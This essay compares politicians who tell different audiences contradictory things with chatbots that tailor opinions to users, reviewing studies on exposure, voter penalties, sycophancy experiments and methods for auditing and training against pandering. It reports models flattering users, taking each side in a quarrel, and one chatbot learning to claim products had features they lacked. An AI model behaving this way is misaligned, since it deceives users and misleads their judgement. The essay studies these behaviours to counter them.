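A politician can broadcast an ambiguous message to everyone, but she can safely send two contradictory messages only while nobody compares them. Exposing her takes four things.

1. **A record.** Somebody needs each message in a form that others can check, such as a letter, a recording or a saved advertisement.
2. **Someone who holds both versions.** A voter with one letter has nothing to compare it with.
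3. **A motive to compare them.** This could be winning an election, selling newspapers or testing a theory.
4. **A channel to the audience.** People who heard one version have to learn about the other from a source they believe.

The political scientists who arranged letters to all 100 senators in 2007 supplied all four themselves, but most constituents have no such help. The chance of exposure is

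P(record) × P(both versions) × P(motive) × P(channel),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each is 50%, the chance of exposure is about 6%. Making a record certain raises it only to about 13%.

### What press coverage changes

A local newspaper can meet most of these requirements by itself, because its reporters record what a representative does, compare it with what she promised and print the result for her constituents. But it is hard to measure how coverage affects her behaviour, since active representatives probably also attract more coverage.

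Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, avoided this problem by using the fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts. *Information and accountability*, a post on a Harvard blog, explains that the fit is close when most people in a district read one newspaper and most of that newspaper's readers live in the district. To measure fit, the researchers multiply each newspaper's share of sales in the district by the share of its readers who live there, then add the results. A paper with 80% of the district's sales and 70% of its readers there contributes 0.56. A big-city paper with 80% of the sales but 10% of its readers there contributes 0.08, and its editors have less reason to cover that district's representative.

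Snyder and Strömberg relied on redistricting, which changes how well congressional districts match newspaper markets for reasons that have little to do with how hard a representative works. Where a poor match reduced coverage, voters were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to describe or rate her. Representatives with less coverage were less likely to testify at congressional hearings or vote against their party, and their areas received less federal spending. The match between districts and television markets had none of these effects (University of Chicago, 2010).

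These results show that coverage changes what representatives do, but the study did not measure whether they contradicted themselves. A representative who breaks with her party more often may be serving her district or pandering to it. A local paper would also struggle to notice if she told donors in another state something different.

### Recordings and leaks

Rival campaigns have the strongest motive to compare a politician's statements. Their opposition researchers collect her votes, speeches and interviews, and often send people to film her public events. They can't easily film a private fundraiser, so evidence of what she said there usually comes from someone who was there.

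In May 2012, Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, spoke to donors at a private house in Florida. WBUR (2013) reports that the donors had paid $50,000 each and that Scott Prouty, a bartender at the event, recorded the speech. Romney said that 47% of Americans were dependent on government and saw themselves as victims.

Clips circulated online for weeks with little effect. The New Civil Rights Movement, a news site, held one back because it could not verify it. The person who made the recording had deliberately degraded the clip to protect his identity. The story spread widely in September, when the magazine Mother Jones obtained the full recording, which had existed since May, and, as Corn (2012) reported, confirmed its authenticity. Until then, the public had lacked a source it could trust.

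The remarks were embarrassing, but they may not have contradicted anything. Romney conceded that they weren't "elegantly stated" (Hunt and Peoples, 2012, *Romney defends 'off the cuff' remarks caught on secret video*), but he stood by them (Mother Jones, 2012, *Romney Reacts to 47 Percent Video*). Corn wrote that Romney had used stark terms he avoided in public, which is a difference in style, and perhaps emphasis, rather than position. The most likely contradiction is his remark that "my job is not to worry about those people." This would conflict with any public promise to govern for everyone if he meant their welfare, but it was only campaign strategy if he meant their votes.

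Hillary Clinton took more care to keep her paid speeches private. After she left the State Department, she spoke to banks and business groups under contracts that prohibited unauthorised recordings. Reporters could not attend, and some blog posts about her remarks disappeared, according to Fortune (2016). She refused to release transcripts during the 2016 primaries. But her campaign had them, and in January 2016 its research director, Tony Carrk, emailed colleagues the most damaging quotations to prepare for attacks. The Intercept (2016) reports that one of his headings was about needing "a private and public position on policy". WikiLeaks published the email a month before the election.

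In a speech in April 2013, Hillary Clinton told an audience from the property and finance industries that "you need both a public and a private position", according to Truthdig's *Hacked Emails Show Clinton Suggesting She Hides Her True Policy Positions*. The remark suggests that she thought it acceptable to say different things in public and private, but it doesn't name a policy on which she had done so. Her comments on trade are better evidence of an inconsistency. RFE/RL's *Latest Leaks Show Clinton Has Different Public, Private Views On Trade* (2016) reports that she told bankers she favoured "open trade and open borders", contrary to her pledges to voters. But Fortune's report on the leak (2016) found it unclear what she had meant by "open borders". She also gave the speeches before her campaign, so she could have changed her mind.

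A useful test of whether two messages contradict each other is whether one person could sincerely hold both positions at once. Reporters and rivals have little reason to apply this test, because they want a damaging quotation. Leaks may therefore hurt a blunt but consistent politician more than a polite one who contradicts herself.

Fact-checkers compare claims with the evidence, so they can catch a politician who tells every audience the same falsehood. But a politician who tells one audience that immigration is too high and another that it is too low may have made no factual error in either speech. To expose her, a fact-checker would have to collect both statements and compare them.

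### What advertising archives contain and miss

A public archive of paid advertising can collect all the versions of a message in one place. Facebook opened its Ad Library in May 2018. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), the library contains the content of each political ad, who paid for it, how much they spent, how many people saw it, and a breakdown of the audience by place and demographic group. A rival or reporter can search it for a candidate's ads on immigration and check whether the ads contradict each other.

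It is harder to find out whom the advertiser was trying to reach. *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019) found that Facebook and Google both had detailed targeting information but left it out of their early archives. Since 2022, Facebook has published targeting information in aggregate for each political advertiser. This can show which criteria a campaign used, but not which group it chose for each message.

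The archive also depends on advertisers to declare that their ads are political. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), a study of Brazil's 2018 elections, found political ads missing from the archive because their sponsors had not declared them. The largest audit, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), covered 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages between July 2020 and February 2021 and measured how well Facebook detected undeclared political ads once they were running.

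| Undeclared ads | Actually political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook flagged them | 32,487 | 40,191 |
| Facebook missed them | 116,963 | Not applicable |

According to the audit's summary, Facebook missed 61% more ads than it detected, but this figure counts wrongly flagged ads as detections. Facebook missed 3.6 times as many political ads as it correctly caught. The number of wrongly flagged ads is an estimate based on the error rate in the United States.

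Most advertisers did declare their ads, however. The missed ads amount to only about 3% of the 4.2 million ads that the pages had declared or Facebook had flagged. The rate was as high as 45% in some countries, compared with 0.85% in the United States. The true number of missed ads is probably higher, because the audit included only pages that had already appeared in Facebook's reports on political advertisers. It would have left out any page that never declared an ad and never got caught.

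Even a small gap in the ad library matters for exposing contradictions, because politicians with something to hide have the most reason not to declare their ads. Facebook keeps declared ads in the library for seven years, but an undeclared ad that it misses disappears from the library as soon as it stops running. If Facebook catches an undeclared ad while it is running, it archives the ad without naming who paid for it, so nobody can reliably match it with the sponsor's other messages.

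### The EU regulation and the platforms' withdrawal

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, would fill several of these gaps. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Its main duties are:

- **Labels.** Publishers must label each political ad with its sponsor, any election or legislation it is linked to, and whether the sponsor used targeting.
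- **Notices.** A fuller notice must give the amounts paid and where the money came from. For targeted ads, it must also describe the groups targeted and the types of personal data used.
- **Records.** Publishers must keep the notices for seven years, and the European Commission must set up a public repository of online political ads.
- **Access.** Journalists, approved researchers, civil society groups, election observers and political actors can request the information free of charge, and should normally get an answer within a month.
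- **Targeting.** Online advertisers may use personal data only if they collected it from the person concerned, who must have given explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions or religion.

The access rule gives a legal right to rival politicians, who have the strongest motive to compare messages. But when a publisher takes down a political ad, the notice information it must keep available covers the sponsor and the money, and not the wording, which somebody looking for contradictions needs most.

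The two largest sellers of online advertising chose to stop selling political ads in the EU. Meta called the regulation's requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and stopped accepting these ads on 6 October 2025. Google also withdrew, arguing that the regulation defined political advertising so broadly that it would be hard to identify reliably at scale, according to Reporter.gr's *TTPA*. Politicians can still post for free on both companies' platforms.

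The repository wasn't ready either. The European Commission adopted the technical rules in April 2026 but was still building it in September. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818*, which contains those rules, leaves the launch date to be announced later. The Commission has invited interested groups to a meeting on 4 November 2026 to review how the regulation is working.

Political ads kept appearing anyway. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes research by the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory, a fact-checking consortium, on the 2026 parliamentary election in Cyprus. The researchers searched the platforms' ad libraries for the names of parties and 753 candidates. They found 2,457 political ads on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned such ads since 2019. Google had only 15, all from one advertiser,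 which the researchers credited to Google's identity checks.

Meta removed fewer than 1% of the ads while they were running. After the researchers met the company, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours. The record was available all along, but nobody had a reason to search it. The project took two people about a month each.

In Hungary, the bans seem to have made political advertising harder to trace. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) reports that a pro-government group spent at least €200,000 on 183 political ads on Meta's platforms after the ban. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, many after they had reached a large audience. Other pages imitated opposition branding to promote small parties' candidates against the main challenger, though those parties denied any connection. Researchers found it nearly impossible to reconstruct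 the content of ads that Google had removed from its archive. Hungary had no authority that could enforce the regulation during the campaign.

Liberties, a campaigning organisation, concludes that influence shifted into less transparent channels. Its examples show that these channels were used, but not how much of this activity would have happened anyway, because Liberties had no comparable election without the bans. Paid influencers are another gap, because platforms don't have to send their posts to the repository, as Liberties pointed out in comments on the draft plan.

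### Deterrence or private channels?

The senators were open about votes that anyone could look up, which is some evidence that the risk of exposure deters contradiction. Clinton's contracts are evidence that politicians also protect private channels. The Hungarian case is weaker evidence of this, because advertisers there were avoiding the platforms' ban and may not have been worried that someone would compare their messages.

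Deterrence and displacement can happen together. Suppose that a politician can gain 2 percentage points of the vote by telling two groups different things in targeted ads, or 0.5 points by doing so at private events, which reach fewer people. Suppose also that exposure would lose her 20 points, though the actual loss depends on how voters react.

| Where she contradicts herself | Chance of exposure without an archive | Expected gain | Chance of exposure with an archive | Expected gain |
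|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ads | 5% | +1.0 points | 30% | −4.0 points |
| Private events | 1% | +0.3 points | 1% | +0.3 points |

An archive changes her best strategy from contradicting herself in the ads to contradicting herself at private events, where the contradictions reach fewer people but are much less likely to be exposed.

Such a move could still make matters worse for ordinary voters. Either group might have heard her real position in the ads. If she states it only at private events, the people most likely to hear it are those who can pay $50,000 to attend.

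None of these studies measured how often politicians contradicted themselves before and after exposure became more likely. On the evidence available, the risk of exposure probably deters politicians from openly contradicting themselves about votes and other facts that anyone can check. It probably has less effect on promises and opinions, which they can save for audiences that keep no record.

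## What voters do when politicians change their position

The risk of exposure deters a politician only if voters mind what they learn. Researchers have mostly studied this in survey experiments, where the penalty ranges from none to a moderate drop in the politician's ratings.

Voters might object to three kinds of inconsistency. A politician may change her position over time, supporting an immigration bill in March and opposing it in September. She may tell one audience that she supports the bill and, in the same week, tell another that she opposes it. Or she may promise to vote for the bill and then vote against it.

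Nearly all the experiments below are about change over time. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) studied a gap between words and actions, in which a president commits the country to a foreign conflict and then backs down. Gooch (2022) falls between the two, comparing a congressional candidate's position during the campaign with the position taken in office. None of these experiments showed voters a politician making contradictory statements to different audiences at the same time, which is very similar to what a chatbot does when it tailors its opinions. Voters might well judge such contradictions more harshly, since a politician can't explain them by saying she has changed her mind.

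### How large the penalty is

Robison (2016) writes in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* that, in most experiments, people rate a politician who has changed position worse than a consistent one. He ran two experiments to test whether an explanation reduces the penalty.

In the first study, 1,550 American adults read about an unnamed candidate's record on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. In the second study, 1,078 people recruited online read about a Democratic or Republican member of Congress accused of switching sides on a patent bill. The description didn't say which side the member had taken. Participants rated the politician's character and how warmly they felt toward him, and Robison combined these ratings into one score.

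| What participants read | Rating, in standard deviations from the comparison group |
|---|---|
| **Immigration bill** (compared with a consistent candidate) | |
| Switched, no explanation | −0.30 |
| Switched, weighed the bill's good and bad effects | −0.26 |
| Switched, appealed to fairness | −0.15 |
| **Patent bill** (compared with a member whose record was not mentioned) | |
| Switched, no explanation | −0.40 |
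| Switched, appealed to conscience | −0.15 |
| Switched, cited new information | −0.04 |
| Accused of switching, but cleared by fact-checkers | −0.28 |

The margins of error are a little under 0.2, so the evidence that explanations help comes mainly from the second experiment, where both explanations clearly improved ratings. In the first experiment, even the appeal to fairness raised ratings by only about 0.15 compared with giving no explanation.

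The member whom fact-checkers cleared of switching still lost 0.28, and he was rated lower than the member who had switched and cited new information. Much of the damage in the second experiment may therefore have come from the accusation itself, although participants may also have doubted the fact-checkers.

Voters' agreement with a politician's new position can offset the penalty for changing it. Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016), in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians*, ran two survey experiments and found that the penalty depended on the issue and faded over time. Voters preferred a candidate who moved toward their view to one who kept a position they disliked. But a candidate could still lose support overall by changing position unless a supermajority of the public favoured the new one.

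A little algebra shows why a bare majority may not be enough. Suppose that agreeing with a voter adds *d* points to the voter's rating of a candidate, and that having switched subtracts *c* points. Compared with staying put, a candidate who switches gains *d − c* among voters who like the new position and loses *d + c* among the others. If a share *m* of voters like the new position, her average rating rises only when

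m > ½ + c / (2d).

If agreeing with a voter gains a politician 20 points and switching positions loses her 5, she needs about 63% of voters on her new side for the switch to help her. If the penalty shrinks to 2.5 points by election day, she needs about 56%.

The choice of comparison also helps to reconcile findings that seem to conflict. Robison cites studies in which people gave lower ratings even to politicians who had moved toward their view, while Gooch cites Croco (2016) as evidence that the public doesn't punish such moves. Voters can rate a politician who switches to their side below one who always agreed with them but above one who never did. A politician deciding whether to switch can't change her past, so the relevant comparison for her is with how voters would rate her if she kept her current position.

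Tomz and Van Houweling, who ran the experiment on vague candidates, also studied politicians who change position in two papers from 2012. Robison takes their work to suggest that voters would hardly punish a politician for adopting an overwhelmingly popular position on a prominent issue. They also argued that voters use consistency to judge whether they can trust a politician in the future.

Voters may not penalize leaders at all for changing their position on a war. *Flip-Flops and High Heels* (Croco and Gartner, 2014) reports survey experiments from 2010 in which people responded to a leader's position on the war and did not fault the leader for changing it.

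### Dishonest, incompetent or better informed

A change of position can suggest that a politician is dishonest, is incompetent or has learned something. In *The Way She Moves* (2024), Meijers tested how 6,957 people in Flanders reacted to politicians who frequently changed position. Participants saw them as less honest, less competent and, above all, less decisive, according to PsyPost's *No gender bias in voter reactions to political flip-flopping, study finds*. Frequent changes are hard to explain by learning, so voters may be more forgiving of a single one.

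Explaining a change of position should help a politician most when an opportunist would struggle to give the same explanation. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 70% chance that a politician is sincere, and that 10% of sincere politicians and 40% of opportunists would switch on a given issue. If she switches, the voter's estimate that she is sincere falls to 37%. If 80% of sincere switchers but only 20% of opportunistic ones could offer her explanation, it brings the estimate back to 70%. If 80% of both groups could offer it, the estimate stays at 37%.

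This fits the finding that politicians succeed when they cite new information, which voters can sometimes check. Robison reports a similar result from Levendusky and Horowitz. Their participants rated a president who backed down worse than a consistent one, unless he said he had changed course because of new information. Robison cautions that people may give presidents more leeway on foreign affairs than on other issues.

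But Robison's own data on motives don't fit so well. In the immigration experiment, people who read an explanation were no more likely to think that the candidate wanted to help constituents or the country. If anything, they put more weight on motives such as winning votes. The explanations also didn't persuade many people that the new position was right. The clearest shift, about half a point on a seven-point scale, came when the candidate moved from opposing the bill to supporting it on grounds of fairness, and liberals accounted for most of it. It remains unclear why explanations help, though people may give a politician some credit for offering a reason even if they don't quite believe it.

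In Robison's patent experiment, people marked down the switch about equally whether or not they belonged to the politician's party, even though supporters might be expected to choose the kindest explanation. *Is There a Trump Effect*, a study of presidents who make threats and back down, likewise describes earlier research as consistently finding that people disapprove of such leaders regardless of party.

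Party loyalty could still protect a politician in an election. A Democrat who thinks less of her senator after a switch may still prefer him to any Republican. Most of these results don't measure that preference, because they are ratings of one politician rather than choices between two.

### When voters never hear about it

Participants in survey experiments always hear about the inconsistency. Outside experiments, many switches never become public, as Robison points out, and many voters miss those that do. If a switch lowers a politician's rating by 0.40 standard deviations among voters who know about it, but only 20% of voters find out, the average drop across all voters is 0.08 standard deviations.

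The experiments may exaggerate the penalty in another way. Robison's immigration experiment gave participants almost no information about the candidate except his record on one bill. Real voters also know a candidate's party and much else.

However, participants read about the switch only once and heard the politician's explanation without an opponent's reply, while a rival campaign can repeat the charge of flip-flopping for months. In *Will Hillary Clinton's flip-flops hurt her*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller expected few voters to be concerned about Clinton's changes of position on a Pacific trade deal and the Keystone pipeline, but they noted that their research couldn't show whether opponents could successfully attack her as opportunistic.

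Politicians' behaviour suggests they often think changing position is worth the risk. In *Keep Your Enemies Closer*, Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues studied the websites of candidates for the US House of Representatives from 2002 to 2016 and French manifestos from 1958 to 2022. They found that candidates moved toward the centre between the primary or first round and the final vote, even though both positions were in writing and rivals could compare them. The penalty for moving may be small, or the votes gained in the centre may outweigh it.

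In Broockman and Butler's field experiments with real legislators' letters, constituents also did little to punish the legislators, but the experiments tested reactions to a position that constituents opposed, not to a change of position.

### How users rate a model that agrees with them

Voters who learn that a politician has contradicted an earlier position may think less of the politician, but users of a sycophantic chatbot tend to think more highly of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. The experiments concerned personal conflicts, not politics.

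In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

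After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality, were 0.61 points more willing to use it again for similar questions, and trusted its competence and integrity more.

The comparison probably overstates how much people prefer flattery to honest advice, because a chatbot told to treat a user's behaviour as unjustified whatever the facts isn't giving honest advice either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. A better comparison would use a chatbot that supported users when they were right and corrected them when they were wrong.

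Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper reports that participants mentioned objectivity about as often whichever version they used. So people liked one version's answers more, but its bias did not stand out to them.

People who trust a chatbot less are not necessarily less influenced by it. In one experiment, some participants read a reply labelled as coming from a person, and others read the same reply labelled as coming from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. A user could therefore give a chatbot a poor rating and still become more convinced that she was right.

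Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. Meng objected in a letter to *Science* that people are likely to be sycophantic too. The researchers replied that any single human baseline is imperfect, because users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor or an assistant (quoted in the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026). The choice of baseline affects how sycophantic the models look, but not the ratings in the experiments.

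### Why one conversation gives the user nothing to punish

Users can see some kinds of inconsistency within a single conversation. A user can see a chatbot reverse its answer after she objects, which is a change over time. She may also notice that it promises to follow an instruction and then ignores it. But a reversal in her favour invites the most charitable of the three inferences, that the chatbot has learned something, in this case from her.

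A user can't see what a chatbot told somebody else. Suppose two flatmates quarrel about money and each asks the same chatbot who was at fault. It tells each that the other was. Both read a sympathetic and apparently objective answer, and neither has any reason to complain. If the difference in the live experiment applied here, each flatmate would rate the chatbot's quality about half a point higher. A chatbot that gave both the same verdict could please only one of them, so its average rating would be lower.

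If a politician had given the flatmates different answers, a rival would gladly show them both. A rival chatbot company has a similar motive but can't see their conversations. The flatmates might compare answers themselves, but most users never meet the person who asked the opposite question.

Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Their live experiment didn't test this, because participants gave their ratings before the researchers told them that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance and that it wasn't a real judgement of them. A second round of ratings after the disclosure would show whether participants lowered them. To measure the penalty for contradicting oneself between audiences, researchers would also have to show participants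 the answer the chatbot gave to the other person in the quarrel.

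## Which checks on pandering could work for language models

The flatmates can't tell that their chatbot is pandering to them, but an auditor could find out by sending it both sides of the quarrel. Every check on human pandering depends on a condition that may hold better or worse for a language model than for a politician.

| Check | What makes it work among people | Does this hold for a model? | Closest counterpart |
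|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Someone obtains both versions and can reach the audience | Yes for an auditor, rarely for a user | Paired-prompt audits with published results |
| Voter penalties | Voters hear about the inconsistency and mind it | Rarely, since users see one conversation and tend to like agreement | Users switching to another assistant |
| Judging by results | Results arrive before the verdict | Sometimes for factual advice, seldom for moral or political opinion | Feedback after consequences |
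| Insulation from approval | The official knows the right answer and shares the public's interests | Only if whatever replaces approval is a good guide | Consistency training, or graders other than the user |
| Hiding the audience's identity | The speaker can't work out who is listening | Partly, since software can delete a label but the user's wording still gives hints | Answering without the user's profile |

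### Auditing with paired prompts

Suppose an auditor asks a model the same four policy questions three times, once with no political cue, once as a liberal, and once as a conservative. The auditor rates each answer on the scale that Fu and colleagues used, from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The ratings below are invented.

| Question | No cue | Liberal user | Conservative user | Gap |
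|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border spending | −1 | −4 | +3 | 7 |
| Carbon tax | −2 | −3 | +1 | 4 |
| Minimum wage | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rent control | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −1 | −2 | +1 | 3 |

The model's answers to the conservative are on average 3 points to the right of its answers to the liberal. The first column shows that the liberal cue moves the model 1 point to the left and the conservative cue moves it 2 points to the right.

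An average gap of zero can hide large shifts, though. If a model moved 7 points toward its users on half the questions and 7 points away from them on the rest, its average gap would be zero. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, argue that favouring one user doesn't make up for a bias against another. The auditor should therefore also average the gaps without their signs, which gives 7 in this example. She should also repeat each prompt with the same cue. If the repeats differ by only 1 point on average, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 7.

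An auditor's choice of labels matters too. In Fu's study, six of the 13 models shifted less for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the group furthest to the right, than for the more moderate "Committed Conservatives". One of them, MiMo-V2-Flash, moved only about 1 point for the first group, so an auditor who used only that label would have thought the model barely tailored its opinions.

Some developers already publish their own political tests. In November 2025, Anthropic released an automated test of "even-handedness" as open-source software so that other companies could run it and check the results. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores for models that are all now old: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

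A high score on this test doesn't rule out tailoring. The aim, as Fortune (2025) quotes it, is to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis." A model could do that and still give a liberal and a conservative different answers to the same question. Scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

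OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that is based on realistic, open-ended conversations but excludes answers that draw on web searches. The test would therefore miss it if a chatbot tailored its answers through its choice of web sources.

### Cues that build up over a conversation

The simplest paired-prompt audit changes one line about the user, but the clues a model could use to infer a real person's politics are usually scattered across weeks of messages. An auditor can't change that person's politics without also changing other parts of their message history.

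Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers with and without each student's history, which averaged about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). But they had to recruit volunteers and record them for two weeks. There are few public collections of long conversations. In WildChat, a widely used collection of real chats, the average interaction has 2.5 turns.

The alternative is to test models with invented users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree inappropriately with a particular fictional user. They varied what came before each message.

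| Before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| That person's profile | +7.0 points |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| Long technical conversation | −1.5 points |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| That person's profile, then long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| That person's profile, then their long personal conversation | +3.5 points |

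The effect of the matching profile alone ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An audit that always starts with an empty conversation would miss this effect. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since the technical conversation slightly reduced agreement and weakened the effect of an earlier profile.

Fu's group suspects that its single-question results understate what happens in practice, because a model may give way gradually over many turns. Bhattacharjee's experiment couldn't test this because the earlier turns were fixed in advance, so the fictional user never reacted to anything the model wrote. The messages also covered much more than politics.

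A regular audit could at least include stored profiles in its pairs. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, checks whether a model defers to exaggerated value claims that match the user's profile. It also checks whether the model acts as if it remembers things the user falsely claims to have told it.

### Whether users would punish a bad score

Being caught pandering hurts a politician because voters can replace her. An audit of a language model puts similar pressure on its developer only if users, business customers or governments care about the result.

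Users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, but perhaps only because they see a single answer. The essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes research its author did with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. The essay also cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though they ended up less informed.

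People may want neutrality on reflection and still enjoy being agreed with. If so, a published score might influence which assistant they choose, but it would do little to change the ratings they give during a conversation, which may feed into training.

### Feedback after the consequences

Raters would be harder to please with a false answer if they had already seen its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping advice. A simulated customer wants a television with a particular resolution and can choose between three, but only the chatbot can see their features. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the paper's method, the customer rates it only after a language model has simulated what would happen next, such as whether the chosen television has the right resolution.

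As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied, but the real value of their choices fell. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to try a small Llama model trained one way or the other. They scored an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

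| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. The simulation raised the chance that the rater learns the result before judging, which is *q* in the pandering models.

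Training on hindsight can help even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the simulation's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the benefit may not extend far beyond the task. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate feedback 70.0%, and the one trained on hindsight 66.7%.

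The raters also still saw the conversation as well as its outcome. Prat's result suggests that judging the outcome alone might sometimes do better.

Shopping is close to an ideal case, because a list of features settles whether the advice was right. Plenty of other factual advice is similar, since raters can check whether a program runs or a tax form is correct. The effect of a rent cap on the supply of housing is also a factual question, but the answer may take years to emerge, and economists may disagree about it even then. A simulated outcome would be little more than the simulating model's opinion about housing policy. If that model leaned left or right, the raters' feedback would train the chatbot to lean the same way.

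Moral and political opinions may have no outcome to simulate. If a user takes a chatbot's advice and her friend forgives her, the forgiveness doesn't show that she was right in the quarrel.

### Replacing the user's approval

A developer who stops rewarding a model for pleasing users has to reward it for something else, and the new reward can have its own faults.

One option is to have an AI grade answers against written criteria instead of having users judge them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write criteria for 20 admirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After training on criteria that emphasised these values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for criteria that emphasised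 their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The danger may therefore be modest, but replacing users with an AI grader doesn't guarantee that the reward stops favouring agreement.

The choice of human raters may matter more. In the HH-RLHF data, raters chose the more agreeable of two responses 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the margin was only 1.5 points. The gap between datasets was widest when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions,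 so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

Consistency training doesn't use raters. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a multiple-choice question, then added a line to the question in which the user favours a wrong option. They trained the model to give its original answer to the altered question. In a second version, they trained the model to keep its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, close to those for the original question. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

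| Model | Before training | After matching answers | After matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most 2.5 points in these models. DPO, a more familiar method, lowered Gemini's score for resisting suggestions to 73.0%.

These were questions with known answers. A developer could apply the same method to political questions by adding a party label instead of a wrong suggestion, but the result would depend heavily on the quality of the original answer. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model behaves well without the cue. If its default answer leans left, consistency training will stop the tailoring but keep the slant, giving everyone the same left-leaning answer. The researchers also warn that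 a model might learn to ignore too much, which could include things the user needs it to consider.

### Hiding who is asking

People are bad at disregarding what they already know, and telling a language model to disregard what it knows doesn't work well either. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes like the flatmates', gave two models both sides' full accounts, and asked each model to choose a side. The versions of each dispute differed only in which account the user called "my side" and in the order of the accounts.

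Calling an account the user's own multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would side with it by about 11,000 on average (an increase of 9.34 in log-odds). Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was even more biased. Both models remained significantly biased when told to ignore which side was the user's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user.

Unlike a person, a language model can consult a copy of itself that never had the biasing information. Christian and Mazor gave a fresh copy of each model the same dispute, with the parties labelled "Person D" and "Person Q", then showed its verdict to the original. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 79% of the time, which made it much less biased, but it accepted verdicts in the user's favour more often (83%) than verdicts against the user (76%).

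Christian and Mazor interpret this as knowing sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that the words "my side" were still in the conversation and kept affecting the output. Either way, a developer could avoid the problem by sending the copy's verdict straight to the user.

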